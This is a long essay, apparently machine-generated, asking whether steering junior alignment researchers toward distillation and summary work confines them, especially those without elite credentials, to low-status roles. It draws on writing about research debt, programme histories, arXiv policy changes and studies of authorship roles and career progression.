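# Whether Steering Junior Researchers Toward Summary Work Confines Them to Low-Status Roles

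## The worry that summary work holds newcomers back

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Much of it takes place outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and non-profits increasingly do the work of making AI models safe. Researchers also publish many of their ideas on internet forums, so newcomers face a scattered literature with no single place to start.

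Newcomers have often been told to start by explaining other people's research, which the field calls distillation (not to be confused with the machine-learning technique of training one model on the outputs of another). This advice gives beginners something useful to do right away, but it also raises the worry that people who start by explaining will keep explaining while others do the research, and that this will happen most to people without a famous university or a well-known referee behind them.

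### Distillation and research debt

The term comes from *Research Debt*, an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) in the online journal Distill. Programmers use "technical debt" to describe the extra maintenance that hastily written software needs later. Olah and Carter argued that researchers build up a similar debt when they publish ideas without making them easy to understand. In *Distillation & Pedagogy*, the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, Raemon (2020) quotes the essay's list of four forms of this debt: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation that a field keeps because they came first, and noise from too many papers.

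Their argument for reducing the debt is based on simple arithmetic. If N researchers want to follow one another's work, each spends effort *a* explaining her own ideas and effort *b* understanding each colleague, so her total effort is roughly *a* + *bN*. As the group grows, *a* stays the same and *bN* rises. Extra effort on explaining lowers *b* for every reader, so the total saving grows with the number of readers. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second adds up to nearly thirty hours. If nobody makes the effort, researchers can no longer keep up with each other, they retreat into narrower specialisms, and the field fragments.

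Olah and Carter called the opposite of research debt "distillation." They wrote that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They warned against handing the job to less skilled non-experts and noted that the people who wanted to do it had no career path.

Later writers have used "distillation" more loosely. Raemon uses it to mean taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. In the discussion under *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), one contributor proposed "a work that takes existing research and reinterprets it in a new light". MAIA, an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teaches distillation as the last stage of an empirical project, after exploration and hypothesis-testing, which makes it part of everyone's own research. The worry concerns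 the older sense of reworking existing research so that others can understand it more easily.

Distillation in that sense is one kind of summary work, as are literature reviews, maps of the field, tutorials and write-ups of a senior researcher's ideas. In original research, the author chooses or shapes the question and claims a new result or argument. The two can overlap, since a distiller who finds an error in the source, or an example that changes how people see it, has done original research.

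### Wentworth's call

In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for people to take up summary work. He complained that many technical alignment researchers explain their results badly, and that even the better writers spend a lot of time on it. Turning the rough mathematics of one result into a post had taken him about two months, and he still did not think the explanation was very good.

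Wentworth described two roles. An independent distiller takes published work, explains what motivated it and what it is for, finds new examples, and reduces the argument to its intuitive core. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This also saves the researcher time, lets outsiders see how the research is going, and may speed it up by supplying good examples. His example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment theorists Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

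The skills Wentworth asked for are demanding. A distiller has to invent examples while reading or discussing mathematics, extract the story from a formal argument, and convey it in words and drawings. She also has to close most of the communication gap herself, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to work hard. An adjunct must write decent things fast, without too much perfectionism, and an independent distiller must manage largely alone. Wentworth thought the bottleneck would be skill for independent distillers and finding a researcher to work with for adjuncts.

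He suggested that aspiring independent distillers start by choosing some research and distilling it. Outsiders can easily judge the results, so a few good pieces can support a grant application, though the first attempts may just be practice. Aspiring adjuncts, he said, should ask researchers and explain what they would offer. To prove themselves first, they can distil some of a researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about part of it and write that up.

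Wentworth believed that Xu had taken up distilling in order to do technical research later. He called this a pretty good strategy and expected it to become a common pathway, so he was presenting summary work as both a specialism and a route into research. Xu did go on to do theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center. But Wentworth gave no other example, and one person's success cannot show how often the strategy works.

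### How newcomers came to be distillers

Steering includes anything that moves a newcomer toward a task, from a line in a career guide to an instruction from a boss. How serious the worry is depends on how much she would lose by saying no.

Public advice is the easiest form of steering to refuse. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) told readers drawn to conceptual work that they could absorb a researcher's worldview by distilling some of that researcher's writing. He suggested that mathematically inclined readers spend about fifty hours reading on a topic and another fifty trying to say something new, "or distilling, if saying something new is too hard". This aside makes distillation a fallback for people who cannot discover anything, whereas Olah and Carter had ranked it equal to discovery. But the aside deserves limited weight, because Rogers-Smith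 said he knew little about theoretical work, and the standard exercise in his much longer advice on experimental work is to rebuild a published model.

*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* introduced a six-week trial course in the autumn of 2022, which its organisers had begun working on around the time of Wentworth's call. Participants would work in groups of three or four with a facilitator, spending two weeks on what makes a distillation useful, three on understanding a source and writing about it, and one on reviewing the result and learning how to distil for a living. One applicant commented that distillation was "my Plan B" if research engineering did not work out.

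A prize is harder to ignore, at least for somebody short of money. Less than three weeks after the call, the student group EA Berkeley opened a distillation contest that required entrants to add a new example or application to their explanation. In August the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $20,000 in prizes, $2,000 per winner, for explainers of AI safety that the public could understand, and specified that this was "not a bounty for original research". A newcomer who doesn't enter loses only her chance of winning, but if nobody pays her to do research, that chance can determine how she spends a month.

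When summary work is a condition of entry, a newcomer who refuses it loses her place. The clearest case predates Wentworth's call. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran a trial of its ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, known as MATS, with Hubinger as the only mentor. The organisers asked the people who taught an introductory alignment course to name promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those they chose for six weeks at ten hours a week. Each participant then picked a piece of research from Hubinger's list and wrote "a distillation and expansion" of it. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would move on to novel research with a mentor. Participants had to write the summary first, but for those who passed, it led to research rather than confining them to summary work.

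For the next round, in summer 2022, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative selected people mainly through questions that each mentor set, followed by a two-week research sprint. In the discussion, a commenter worried about candidates who failed to find a mentor and suggested that the programme could pay them to distil safety materials instead, which would give the distilling to people who had missed out on research.

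A supervisor's assignment is the hardest to refuse, because the supervisor also provides mentoring, a reference and perhaps a salary. The adjunct role fits this pattern closely. Rogers-Smith advised beginners to work on what their supervisor finds interesting, since those who pursue their own ideas early usually get little mentorship. That advice is sensible, but it also gives a junior researcher whose supervisor wants write-ups good reason to keep producing them. These arrangements are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how common they are in alignment.

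It is uncertain how much of this Wentworth caused. The Stanford trial came four months before his post, and a later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* thought the community had been ready for a wave of distillation projects anyway. The reviewer also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, people who would invest in a skill, while contests and training programmes mostly produced distillations. A forum commenter, grant, suggested that beginners ended up writing them because most people who could distil really well become researchers instead, while a newcomer can write a good, if not great, distillation that a senior researcher can check in far less time than it would take to write. This division of labour is efficient, but it also gives the explaining to the people with the least standing.

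### The worry as an argument

Set out in full, the worry has four premises:

1. Summary work has low status: other researchers esteem it, and the people who do it, less than original research and its authors.
2. The field steers newcomers toward summary work.
3. The steering is stronger for newcomers without elite credentials, meaning degrees, affiliations or recommendations from highly ranked institutions or well-known researchers.
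4. Doing summary work lowers a newcomer's later chance of doing original research.

It follows that steering junior researchers toward summary work confines them, especially those without elite credentials, to low-status roles.

Summary work may have low status without doing newcomers lasting harm, as in any trade where apprentices sweep the floor before they learn the craft. A field could also admire its explainers but hold them back by leaving them no time for their own research questions. Evidence that senior researchers look down on explaining therefore does little to show whether it harms anyone's career.

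If the claim about steering is false, newcomers take up summary work because they like it or learn from it. Any harm to their prospects would still be real, but better advice would prevent little of it. The record from 2021 and 2022 supports a modest form of the claim, since several organisations encouraged newcomers to distil and one required it. This does not show how many newcomers followed the encouragement, or how many would have done something else without it.

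The claim about credentials depends on the claim about steering, because if newcomers aren't steered toward summary work, the burden of it can't fall on them unequally. If only the credentials claim is false, the burden falls equally on all newcomers, and the complaint is about wasted talent rather than fairness. The credentials claim can also be true without any favouritism, since a rule applied equally to everyone is hardest on people with no other options.

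The worry depends on the claim that summary work harms newcomers' later chances. If that claim is false, the work doesn't confine anyone, even if it has low status and is unfairly distributed. The claim is also the hardest of the four to test, because it is causal. If programmes give summary work to applicants they already rate lower, those applicants may do less original research afterwards for unrelated reasons.

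### Two newcomers

Two hypothetical newcomers, Ruth and Agnes, illustrate the difficulty. They know the same mathematics, have finished the same introductory course, and would produce research of the same quality if given the same opportunities. Ruth went to a famous university and will get a reference from a well-known researcher in the field, while Agnes has neither advantage.

The difference between Ruth and Agnes matters before either has written anything. Rogers-Smith reported that publications and reference letters largely decide who gets into a machine-learning doctorate, and that most research leads, the people who propose and direct projects, have one. He could also name ten people without a doctorate who were doing such work and clearly deserved funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* tells readers who could enter a top-ten machine-learning PhD that this would put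 them on track to become research leads. Ruth may well be such a reader. The organisers of MATS believed that many potential alignment researchers had enough talent but lacked contacts, peers or money, and Agnes fits that description.

Suppose Ruth and Agnes both read the advice to distil. Ruth's referee finds her a place on an experiment, and she never gets round to writing a distillation. Agnes has no such offer, and a distillation is the easiest way for her to show strangers what she can do. If a programme makes distilling a condition of entry, Ruth can apply elsewhere. If a supervisor asks for a third write-up in a row, Ruth can risk annoying him by refusing because she has another reference, but Agnes cannot. Agnes ends up doing most of the explaining even though nobody has treated the two differently.

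Writing a distillation does not necessarily harm Agnes. Ruth would have given up time on an experiment if she had spent those weeks writing one. Agnes might have given up only evenings of reading alone, and her piece might win her a mentor. Much then depends on whether the mentor offers her a question of her own or another paper to explain.

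## Why explaining ranks below discovering, and when it does not

The premise that summary work has low status is easy to confuse with the claims that it is easy, useless, or no help to a career. Status is the esteem of other researchers. Promotability is how much doing a task improves a person's evaluation and advancement, whatever its value to the group. Difficulty is the skill and effort the task takes, and usefulness is how much it helps readers and the field.

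A task can score high on one of these and low on another. Checking a colleague's proof takes skill and can save a project, but a hiring committee will probably never hear of it. A routine variation on a known experiment may impress nobody and still lengthen a publication list. Agnes's first distillation could win her an interview with a mentor who thinks little of distillations in general, which would make the work promotable for her despite its low status. The same mentor would learn little new from her fifth, even if it was harder to write and helped more readers.

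### A role without a career

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter concluded that so few researchers distil because it isn't worth the time it takes away from pursuing results. They didn't think researchers dislike the work, since many people want to do it. They also considered whether researchers might want to slow down competitors or make their own work look difficult, especially if it is dull or does not reproduce, but in their experience most good researchers cared little about such things.

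Olah and Carter traced distillers' poor prospects for promotion to the low status of their work. An aspiring distiller lacks a career path, places to learn, examples and role models, but they thought the deeper problem was that "their work isn't seen as a real research contribution". Olah had received a good deal of informal support himself, but they considered such support too unreliable and too little advertised to build a career on.

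They were writing from experience in machine learning, without a survey, and they were introducing a journal meant to solve the problem they described. Five years later, the evidence from alignment was more mixed. In the comments on Wentworth's call for distillers, one person offered to pay for the work. Another urged grant-makers to be impressed by good teaching material even when it contains nothing new, and suspected that grant-makers already were.

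Olah and Carter hold that distilling takes as much understanding as discovery. If they are right, a newcomer who is not ready to do research is not ready to distil either. She will write something weaker, and readers will judge both her and the genre by it. There is some sign that this happened. The reviewer who looked back on Wentworth's call thought a few of the resulting distillations were great but many felt "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Most of the writers were still learning, so good pieces became harder to find among the rest. This is one reader's reaction, but it suggests that steering beginners toward distillation may have helped lower its status.

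The advice makes more sense if a beginner's piece aims lower than the new notation, pictures or abstractions that Olah and Carter had in mind. A newcomer can do something easier and explain what confused her last month, which she still remembers and an expert has probably forgotten. The commenter who addressed grant-makers recommended that anyone who has been confused by a text and then become less confused write what would have helped. This commenter had spent their first few months in the field writing unoriginal teaching material and found it a great way to learn. The commenter suspected that a later, longer project had taught its writer more than it would teach any reader.

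A piece like that can be well worth writing even if few people should read it. But it is an exercise, and no field esteems exercises much. Agnes has no other public work, so strangers may take her exercise as the best she can do.

### Who does the writing in research teams

Evidence from co-authored papers suggests that senior scientists do not leave the writing to their juniors. One would expect them to if scientists looked down on explaining itself.

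Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, analysed the statements in which co-authors declare who did what. They collected 89,575 of these from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, with about two-thirds coming from *PLOS ONE*. They picked out the 25 most common activities and used a clustering algorithm to group those that the same authors tended to report together. Three groups emerged:

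- **Leadership:** conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing.
- **Direct support:** mostly hands-on work such as preparing materials, collecting data, performing experiments and analysing results.
- **Indirect support:** contributions before and after the main work, such as providing things, commenting, discussing and editing.

The people who write a paper are usually those who direct the research. Editing also improves an explanation, but it counts as supporting work.

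Xu and colleagues then calculated each team's L ratio, the share of its authors who took part in leading activities. For example, a four-person team with one leader has an L ratio of 1/4. The average was about 0.4. To study papers without contribution statements, they trained a model to predict each author's role and applied it to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015.

Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, where few people lead, while supporting authors published more in flatter ones. Xu and colleagues also compared the same researchers across different teams, to control for lasting differences in talent, and found that they became more productive and had more opportunities to lead as they moved to flatter teams.

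This is weaker evidence about careers than it appears. In the preprint of the study, Xu and colleagues defined productivity as the number of papers an author published in the same year as the paper under analysis, so a high score does not mean that the author later became an independent researcher. A person may also move to a flatter team because her career is already going well. The model that assigned the roles used each author's career age and number of earlier papers, so part of the link between supporting roles and publishing less may come from how it assigned them. Xu and colleagues called the causality unclear.

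The finding is also limited as evidence about summary work, because all these authors were reporting their own team's research. The L ratio counts anyone who took part in the writing as a leader, so a junior who wrote up her mentor's ideas and had no say in them would count as one. The finding shows that writing usually comes with authority over the research, but it cannot show that writing gives authority to someone who lacks it.

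Contribution statements also have a weakness, since the senior author often decides what they contain. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, avoided this by estimating each author's contribution from the source files of 1.6 million papers. Scientists who use the typesetting system LaTeX often define macros, which are personal shorthand for symbols and formatting. If a paper contained a macro that one of its authors had used before, Pei and colleagues counted that author as a probable contributor. In one two-author paper, they matched 8 macros to the first author and 40 to the second, and credited them with one-sixth and five-sixths of the writing.

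They then examined 411,808 papers section by section. First authors, who are often junior, concentrated on the methods, experiments and results. Last authors, who in many fields are the senior supervisors, concentrated on the introduction and discussion. In those sections, a writer explains why a question matters and what the answer means, which is much of what a distiller does for someone else's paper.

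Pei and colleagues measured how each author's macros were spread over the sections, not how much each author wrote, and first authors still wrote the most overall. A professor who writes little may put most of it in the introduction and still write less of that section than her student does. The method also misses people publishing their first paper, who have no earlier macros to match, and it probably gives too much credit to authors with long records. When Pei and colleagues checked it against 469 self-reports, 87 per cent of the writers it identified had reported writing, and it identified 71 per cent of those who reported writing.

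Both studies cover only people named on the paper, so they leave out work done without credit, such as ghostwritten peer review. A journal invites an established researcher to review a manuscript, a junior member of his group writes the review, and he submits it without mentioning her. An invitation to review is a mark of standing, and the review takes the same knowledge whoever writes it, but the editor credits the researcher who was invited. Though the junior researcher may learn a lot, nobody outside the group can respect or promote her for it.

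### arXiv's rule on review articles

arXiv, the online repository where computer science researchers post papers before peer review, recently began to treat summaries explicitly differently from new results. On 31 October 2025 it announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. Other papers did not need prior peer review.

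In explaining the change, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that large language models had made them easy to produce on demand, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. It said many were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Its *Policies for specific content types* lists lecture notes and translations among the submissions it typically accepts, but not review articles. arXiv also asks for novel results in every type of submission, which a translation is unlikely to contain.

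Before the change, arXiv made exceptions for reviews of academic interest by known researchers. So the rule does not treat all summaries as inferior. A review is acceptable only if a respected scientist wrote it or referees have approved it.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews and other research by title and abstract, then ran two detectors of machine-written text on both groups. One detector flagged 43.3 per cent of the computer-science reviews from 2025, against 23.3 per cent of the other papers. But reviews are a small share of the papers people post. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers were machine-written that year, so a rule against reviews does not cover most machine-written papers.

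Those figures probably overstate how many papers a machine wrote in full. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the complete text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9 per cent of them. They could also see only the papers that arXiv had posted, and reviews may be a larger share of the rejected papers, which also take up moderators' time. Still, the numbers make it doubtful that machine-written text alone explains the rule. Elazar and Antoniak suggest that arXiv may instead be targeting the kind of writing that moderators consider easiest to generate. On that reading, summaries have lost status as they have come to seem easier to produce.

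The ranking also varies by subfield. Elazar and Antoniak classed 2.4 per cent of computer-vision papers as reviews, but 49.2 per cent of papers in Computers and Society, where they regard synthesis as core scholarship. The research topic with the highest share was "Safety Research", at 59.7 per cent. That label comes from a general catalogue of scholarly works and may include other kinds of safety, so the figure is weak evidence about alignment in particular. Still, these shares show that summarising and arguing from the literature is ordinary work in some areas.

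arXiv has since tightened its rules for research papers too. In May 2026 it introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated material that they have plainly not checked, for instance with invented references. ETV Bharat (2026) reported that banned authors must afterwards get their papers through peer review before posting them. Then, on 1 October 2026, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit on how often anyone may submit. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as in the same month two years before. Each author may now submit two new papers a month.

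For Agnes, the rule on reviews matters most. She could once have tried to post a survey of a small alignment topic on arXiv and cited it in her applications. Now a journal or conference has to accept the survey before she can post it, while a professor who writes at a journal's invitation already has a venue. First-time contributors of any kind also need an endorsement from an established researcher, which Ruth can get from her referee. Agnes can still publish on the alignment forums, where the rule does not apply, but employers outside the field may not know the value of a good forum post.

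### The objection that distillation is research

Some people in alignment don't see explaining and discovering as separate activities. The commenter who recommended writing for one's former self weakly disagreed with treating distillation as a separate category from original research, because researchers also read things, get confused and gradually become less confused. The main difference is that researchers may not write down how they became less confused.

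Another commenter suspected that the distinction comes from thinking of alignment as mathematics. A theorem may be badly written up, but it is a finished unit that someone else can explain. Conceptual work on alignment is more like a long argument carried on through posts, objections, clarifications and retractions, in which explaining a position is hard to separate from contributing to the debate. The same commenter found the word "distillation" off-putting and asked why alignment could not use "writing", "teaching" and "explaining", as other fields do.

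Another commenter in the same discussion defended the separation. The commenter thought that many people who want to become alignment researchers would not be good enough to do very effective research, and that many of them might do more good as distillers. This is meant kindly, but it ranks distillation below research by treating it as work for people who aren't good enough at research. It also conflicts with Olah and Carter's view of the work.

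The objection is convincing about skills but less so about status, because other researchers see the finished piece and not the thinking behind it. A grant-maker who reads two posts can usually tell which one contains a new claim, and may reward that one even if the other took more thought. The objection matters in borderline cases, since a piece can begin as a summary and end with a new claim.

### Four pieces of summary work

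Writing up a mentor's research agenda, meaning the questions he wants to pursue and why, can be hard for a student. If he has only explained it in conversation, she may have to supply the examples and fill gaps in the argument. The result can be very useful to him, but readers will call it his agenda and credit him with the ideas. What she gains depends largely on him: whether her name is on the piece, what he writes in her reference, and whether he lets her work on one of the questions.

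A professor who writes an invited review also reads and restates other people's work, but she decides which papers matter, where the evidence is weak and what remains open. The invitation is a sign of esteem, so some of the review's status comes from her, and a newcomer who wrote the same text would not get that part of the status. If one of her students drafts half of it and is credited only in the acknowledgements, the review keeps its high status, but the student is in much the same position as the ghostwriter of a peer review.

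Suppose Agnes is distilling a paper and finds that one of its main steps fails. She now has a new claim of her own, but it helps her only if she is free to publish it. If she chose the paper herself, she can post the correction and readers can check it. If she is writing for the paper's author, she would naturally tell him privately, and he may repair the step before anyone else sees it. The research improves equally in both cases, but people outside the collaboration learn what she did only in the first.

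A map of a field sorts its research by problem, method or assumption. It need not contain new results, but its author chooses the categories, and these can affect which problems other people notice and work on. A strong map includes judgements about which questions are open and which approaches deserve more effort, whereas a weak one is the kind of annotated bibliography that arXiv complained about. A beginner can compile a bibliography fairly quickly, but the judgements are much harder for her to make, and readers have less reason to trust them from a stranger.

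### Explaining without a say

These cases suggest that researchers give little status to explaining when the explainer has no say in the question or the conclusions. That would account for why the student's write-up ranks low and the review and the strong map rank higher. It also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that writing goes together with conceiving and interpreting, and arXiv's complaint that poor reviews do not discuss open problems.

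But readers may instead be responding to reputation, since most people who have a say are already well known. arXiv's old exception for known researchers supports this view, and so does ghostwritten peer review, where the person who signs gets the credit even though the junior made the judgements. The two explanations predict the same outcome for the professor but not for Agnes. If esteem comes from having a say, she can gain it by choosing her own topic and defending a conclusion about it, but if it comes from reputation, doing so will help her little until people know who she is. These studies cannot separate the two explanations, because none compares unknown authors who chose their question with unknown authors who did not.

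Both explanations probably hold to some degree, and parts of computer science also penalize explanatory work itself. Even if an unknown author there chooses her question, reads everything on it and argues for her own conclusion, arXiv will not post her review article until a referee has approved it. It would not require this for a paper reporting a small experiment.

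## What junior researchers do in laboratories and which roles lead upward

A low-status task does little lasting harm if it leads to a better one. Few careers in alignment are long enough to study yet, but laboratories have given beginners minor tasks for centuries, and many journals now publish who did what on each paper. Hardly any of this evidence concerns summary work, but it does show how people in other trades got past their first job and what tended to happen to researchers who stayed in minor roles.

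### Apprentices and technicians

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger argued in *Situated Learning* (1991) that people learn a trade by taking part in it from the start, which they called "legitimate peripheral participation". The learner does a small part of the work the group needs and watches or discusses the rest. Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* reproduces the book's main cases at length.

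Apprenticeships among Vai and Gola tailors in West Africa in the 1970s lasted five years on average. Apprentices learned the steps of making each garment in reverse order. They started with finishing, such as attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally to cut the cloth. By handling almost finished garments, they learned how the whole fitted together, and by sewing the pieces, they learned why each had its shape. Beginners also ruined less cloth this way, since they could unpick a crooked hem but couldn't undo a bad cut.

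Another case is US Navy quartermasters, who plot a ship's position. Six people share the task when a ship enters harbour. Novices start by measuring depth or taking bearings, then move from post to post toward the chart, where a more experienced colleague combines the readings. By the time a novice reaches the chart, he has produced every kind of reading that goes onto it.

Lave and Wenger also described an apprenticeship that failed. In American supermarkets, an apprentice meat cutter usually started at the automatic wrapping machine. If he did the job well, the manager kept him there until another apprentice arrived, and if none came he could wrap meat for years. In some shops he couldn't see the experienced cutters at work. One apprentice was scared to go into the back room because everyone there knew so much and he knew nothing. Managers kept apprentices at the wrapping machine because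 they made more money when each person did the task he already did efficiently, not because they wanted to hold anyone back.

Distilling is like hemming cuffs in that it comes near the end of a project, lets a newcomer see how the parts of a finished result fit together, and does little harm if the first attempt is clumsy. Choosing a research question is more like cutting the cloth, because a bad choice can waste months. So it can make sense for newcomers to begin with explaining, provided that they later move on to other work. Unlike the tailor's apprentice, the meat cutter didn't know what he would learn next, and the manager left him at the machine because he was good at it. A researcher who dislikes writing has a similar reason to keep a junior colleague who explains well in that role.

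The comparison is limited because a finished paper hides more of the work than a pair of trousers does, leaving out most of the failed attempts and abandoned questions. An adjunct distiller, who hears a researcher think aloud, sees more of that hidden work than someone who reads papers at home. Lave and Wenger also denied that they were recommending a teaching technique, calling their idea "a way of understanding learning" in a passage quoted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*. Their cases show how an apprenticeship can succeed or fail, but not how often either happens.

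Other laboratory workers do skilled jobs that were never meant to lead to research of their own. The historian Steven Shapin, in *The Invisible Technician* (1989), studied the assistants of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. They ran his apparatus, recorded observations and sometimes drafted reports, but Boyle seldom named them in print. Shapin thought this had less to do with skill than with social standing, because a paid servant could not vouch for a result as a gentleman could. *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), by Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky, describes technicians in modern biology laboratories who turned living material into data. This work took practical knowledge that the scientists often lacked, but the technicians got little of the credit.

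An apprentice and a technician can do the same task equally well, but doing it well gives the apprentice access to the next task. Being a technician is a good job, and many people choose it. It becomes confinement when someone took the work to become a researcher and the work itself keeps her from becoming one. If Agnes is writing up her mentor's ideas, she can't tell from the task whether she is an apprentice or a technician. She would learn more by asking what her predecessor went on to do.

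### Three roles and four career stages

Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020), in *Task specialization across research careers*, tried to measure how researchers' roles change over time. They began with 70,694 papers in medicine and the life sciences, published in seven PLoS journals between 2006 and 2013. Authors in these journals declare whether they wrote the paper, conceived and designed the experiments, performed them, analysed the data, or contributed reagents, materials or tools.

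Most journals did not record this, so Robinson-Garcia and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict it. The model used seven facts about a paper and its author: the author's position in the list, the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, the type of document, the years since the author's first publication, and the author's average number of papers per year. When they tested it on PLoS papers they had held back, it got between 6 and 8 per cent of the contributions wrong. They then applied it to the publication records of 222,925 of the authors, covering 6.2 million papers.

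They divided careers into four stages by the time since a person's first publication:

- junior: less than 5 years
- early career: 5 to 15 years
- mid-career: 15 to 30 years
- late career: 30 years or more

For each person at each stage, they took the median predicted probability of each contribution. They then looked for a few extreme patterns, or archetypes, such that they could describe everyone as a mixture of them. This gave three roles:

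- Leaders scored high on every contribution except performing experiments, and highest on writing and conceiving.
- Specialized researchers scored high on performing experiments and analysing data.
- Supporting researchers had generally low scores on everything.

The study classified each person by the role with the most weight in her mixture, so someone who was 45 per cent leader and 40 per cent specialized counted as a leader. It found no leaders among the juniors and no specialized researchers in late career.

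The study uses "supporting" more narrowly than usual, to mean researchers who do a little of several things. A student who runs every experiment but has no say in what they are for has a supporting role in the everyday sense, but she would probably count as specialized in the study.

The table shows how many people in each role went on to the next stage.

| Role at the earlier stage | Junior to early career | Early to mid-career | Mid- to late career |
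|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | none at this stage | 84% | 37% |
| Specialized | 93% | 30% | 1% |
| Supporting | 83% | 16% | 2% |

The role a person held as a junior made little difference to whether she reached early career. But among early-career researchers, leaders were more than five times as likely to reach mid-career as those in supporting roles.

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues also report that 98 per cent of those who reached late career had been specialized as juniors. By itself, this is weak evidence that starting with hands-on tasks helps, because about 85 per cent of all juniors were specialized. The stronger evidence is that supporting juniors made up about 15 per cent of juniors but only 2 per cent of those who reached late career. Roughly 14 per cent of specialized juniors got that far, against fewer than 2 per cent of supporting ones.

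Specialized juniors also did more than the name "specialized" implies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the specialized junior archetype scored 0.53 on writing and 0.49 on conceiving, while the supporting one scored 0.29 and 0.28. So most of the people who later became senior scientists had started in the broader of the two junior roles. They did the bench work and probably also helped with the design and the writing.

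### Why the gap is probably smaller than it looks

The data ended in 2017, so only people who first published by about 2002 could have reached mid-career, and only those who first published by about 1987 could have reached late career. A biologist who first published in 2008, for example, would have entered early career in 2013 and been there for four years when the data ended. The study counts her among those who did not progress, though she may run a laboratory today.

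The same cut-off affects the role the study assigns her. For her early career, the study used papers from her fifth to ninth years, but for someone who started in 1995 it used papers up to the fifteenth year. Because the predicted chance of writing papers and conceiving research rises with seniority, covering only the first half of the stage makes the younger biologist less likely to count as a leader. She also cannot count as having progressed, and neither result has anything to do with her tasks.

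The sample includes only people who published in a PLoS journal between 2006 and 2013, so it leaves out older researchers who quit before then. A chemist who started in 1982 and gave up in 1995 isn't in the data, whatever role he had. The percentages in the table therefore aren't the chances that a newcomer would face.

The cut-off affects the step from junior to early career least, because most of the sample had time to take it. At that step, the gap between the two roles is ten percentage points. But the study also left out anyone with fewer than five publications, which removes most people who tried research briefly and left. The figures for both roles are therefore too high, and the true gap could be wider.

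Like Xu and colleagues' model, this one estimated people's contributions partly from their seniority and how often they published. This is a weakness because people who publish often are also more likely to be publishing ten years later.

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues originally titled their paper *Task specialization and its effects on research careers*. A reviewer objected that "its effects" implied causation, and they agreed and removed the words. Their study can show that people in some roles tend to disappear from the record, but not that the role made them leave.

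### Moving between roles

According to the published study, people often moved from the leader role into the other two, but not the other way. The largest such shift came in late career, when 66 per cent of those who remained were in the supporting role, although most of them had been leaders in mid-career. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues suggest that senior scientists leave leadership to younger colleagues. Late-career researchers in the supporting role published more than those in other roles at the same stage. In the model, a professor who contributes a little to many papers can look similar to a student who does routine lab work for two.

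Moves from specialized roles into leadership were more common than the study's wording suggests. In their reply to the reviewers, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues reported that 19.7 per cent of the people who were specialized in early career became leaders in mid-career. Only 30 per cent of the specialized group reached mid-career, so about two-thirds of those who did became leaders.

According to the same reply, leaders made up 37.1 per cent of the sample in early career, and 68.5 per cent of them were leaders again in mid-career. These repeat leaders were about 25 per cent of the sample, but mid-career leaders as a whole were 35.6 per cent, so nearly three in ten mid-career leaders had not been leaders in early career. A fair number of people do move up from minor roles, though most people in minor roles drop out of the record before they can.

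### Women and men

Men and women started out in nearly the same roles, with 87 per cent of junior men and 84 per cent of junior women specialized. In early career, 43 per cent of men were leaders, compared with only 27 per cent of women. The gap narrowed to 77 against 65 per cent in mid-career and 35 against 31 per cent in late career. Early career is also when being a leader is associated with the largest advantage in reaching the next career stage, so a gap matters more then than it would later.

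Early role doesn't fully explain the difference in advancement between men and women. Among early-career leaders, 71 per cent of men were leaders again in mid-career, compared with 61 per cent of women. A reviewer asked whether gender or early role better predicted advancement, and Robinson-Garcia and colleagues answered that they would need a more suitable dataset to tell.

The calendar problem may exaggerate these figures too. If the women in the sample started later than the men on average, which is likely in the life sciences, the study covered less of their early careers and was more likely to class them as specialized. But other evidence suggests the gap is at least partly real. Woo and Lee (2024) used a simpler test that didn't require guessing who contributed what. They counted scientists as lead types if they had published at least one first-author paper in their career. They found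 that lead careers in chemistry and biology had traditionally been more common among men.

Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed groups of life scientists who had started at the same time, to avoid mixing generations. Women's chance of still being in science after 15 years ranged from 47.8 per cent in the agricultural and biological sciences to 27.6 per cent in immunology and microbiology, and men's was about a fifth higher. The gap widened over a career, though it was slightly smaller for those who started in 2010 than in 2000. This confirms that women leave at higher rates, but it doesn't show whether the tasks they did early on contributed.

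### Where a summary writer would fit

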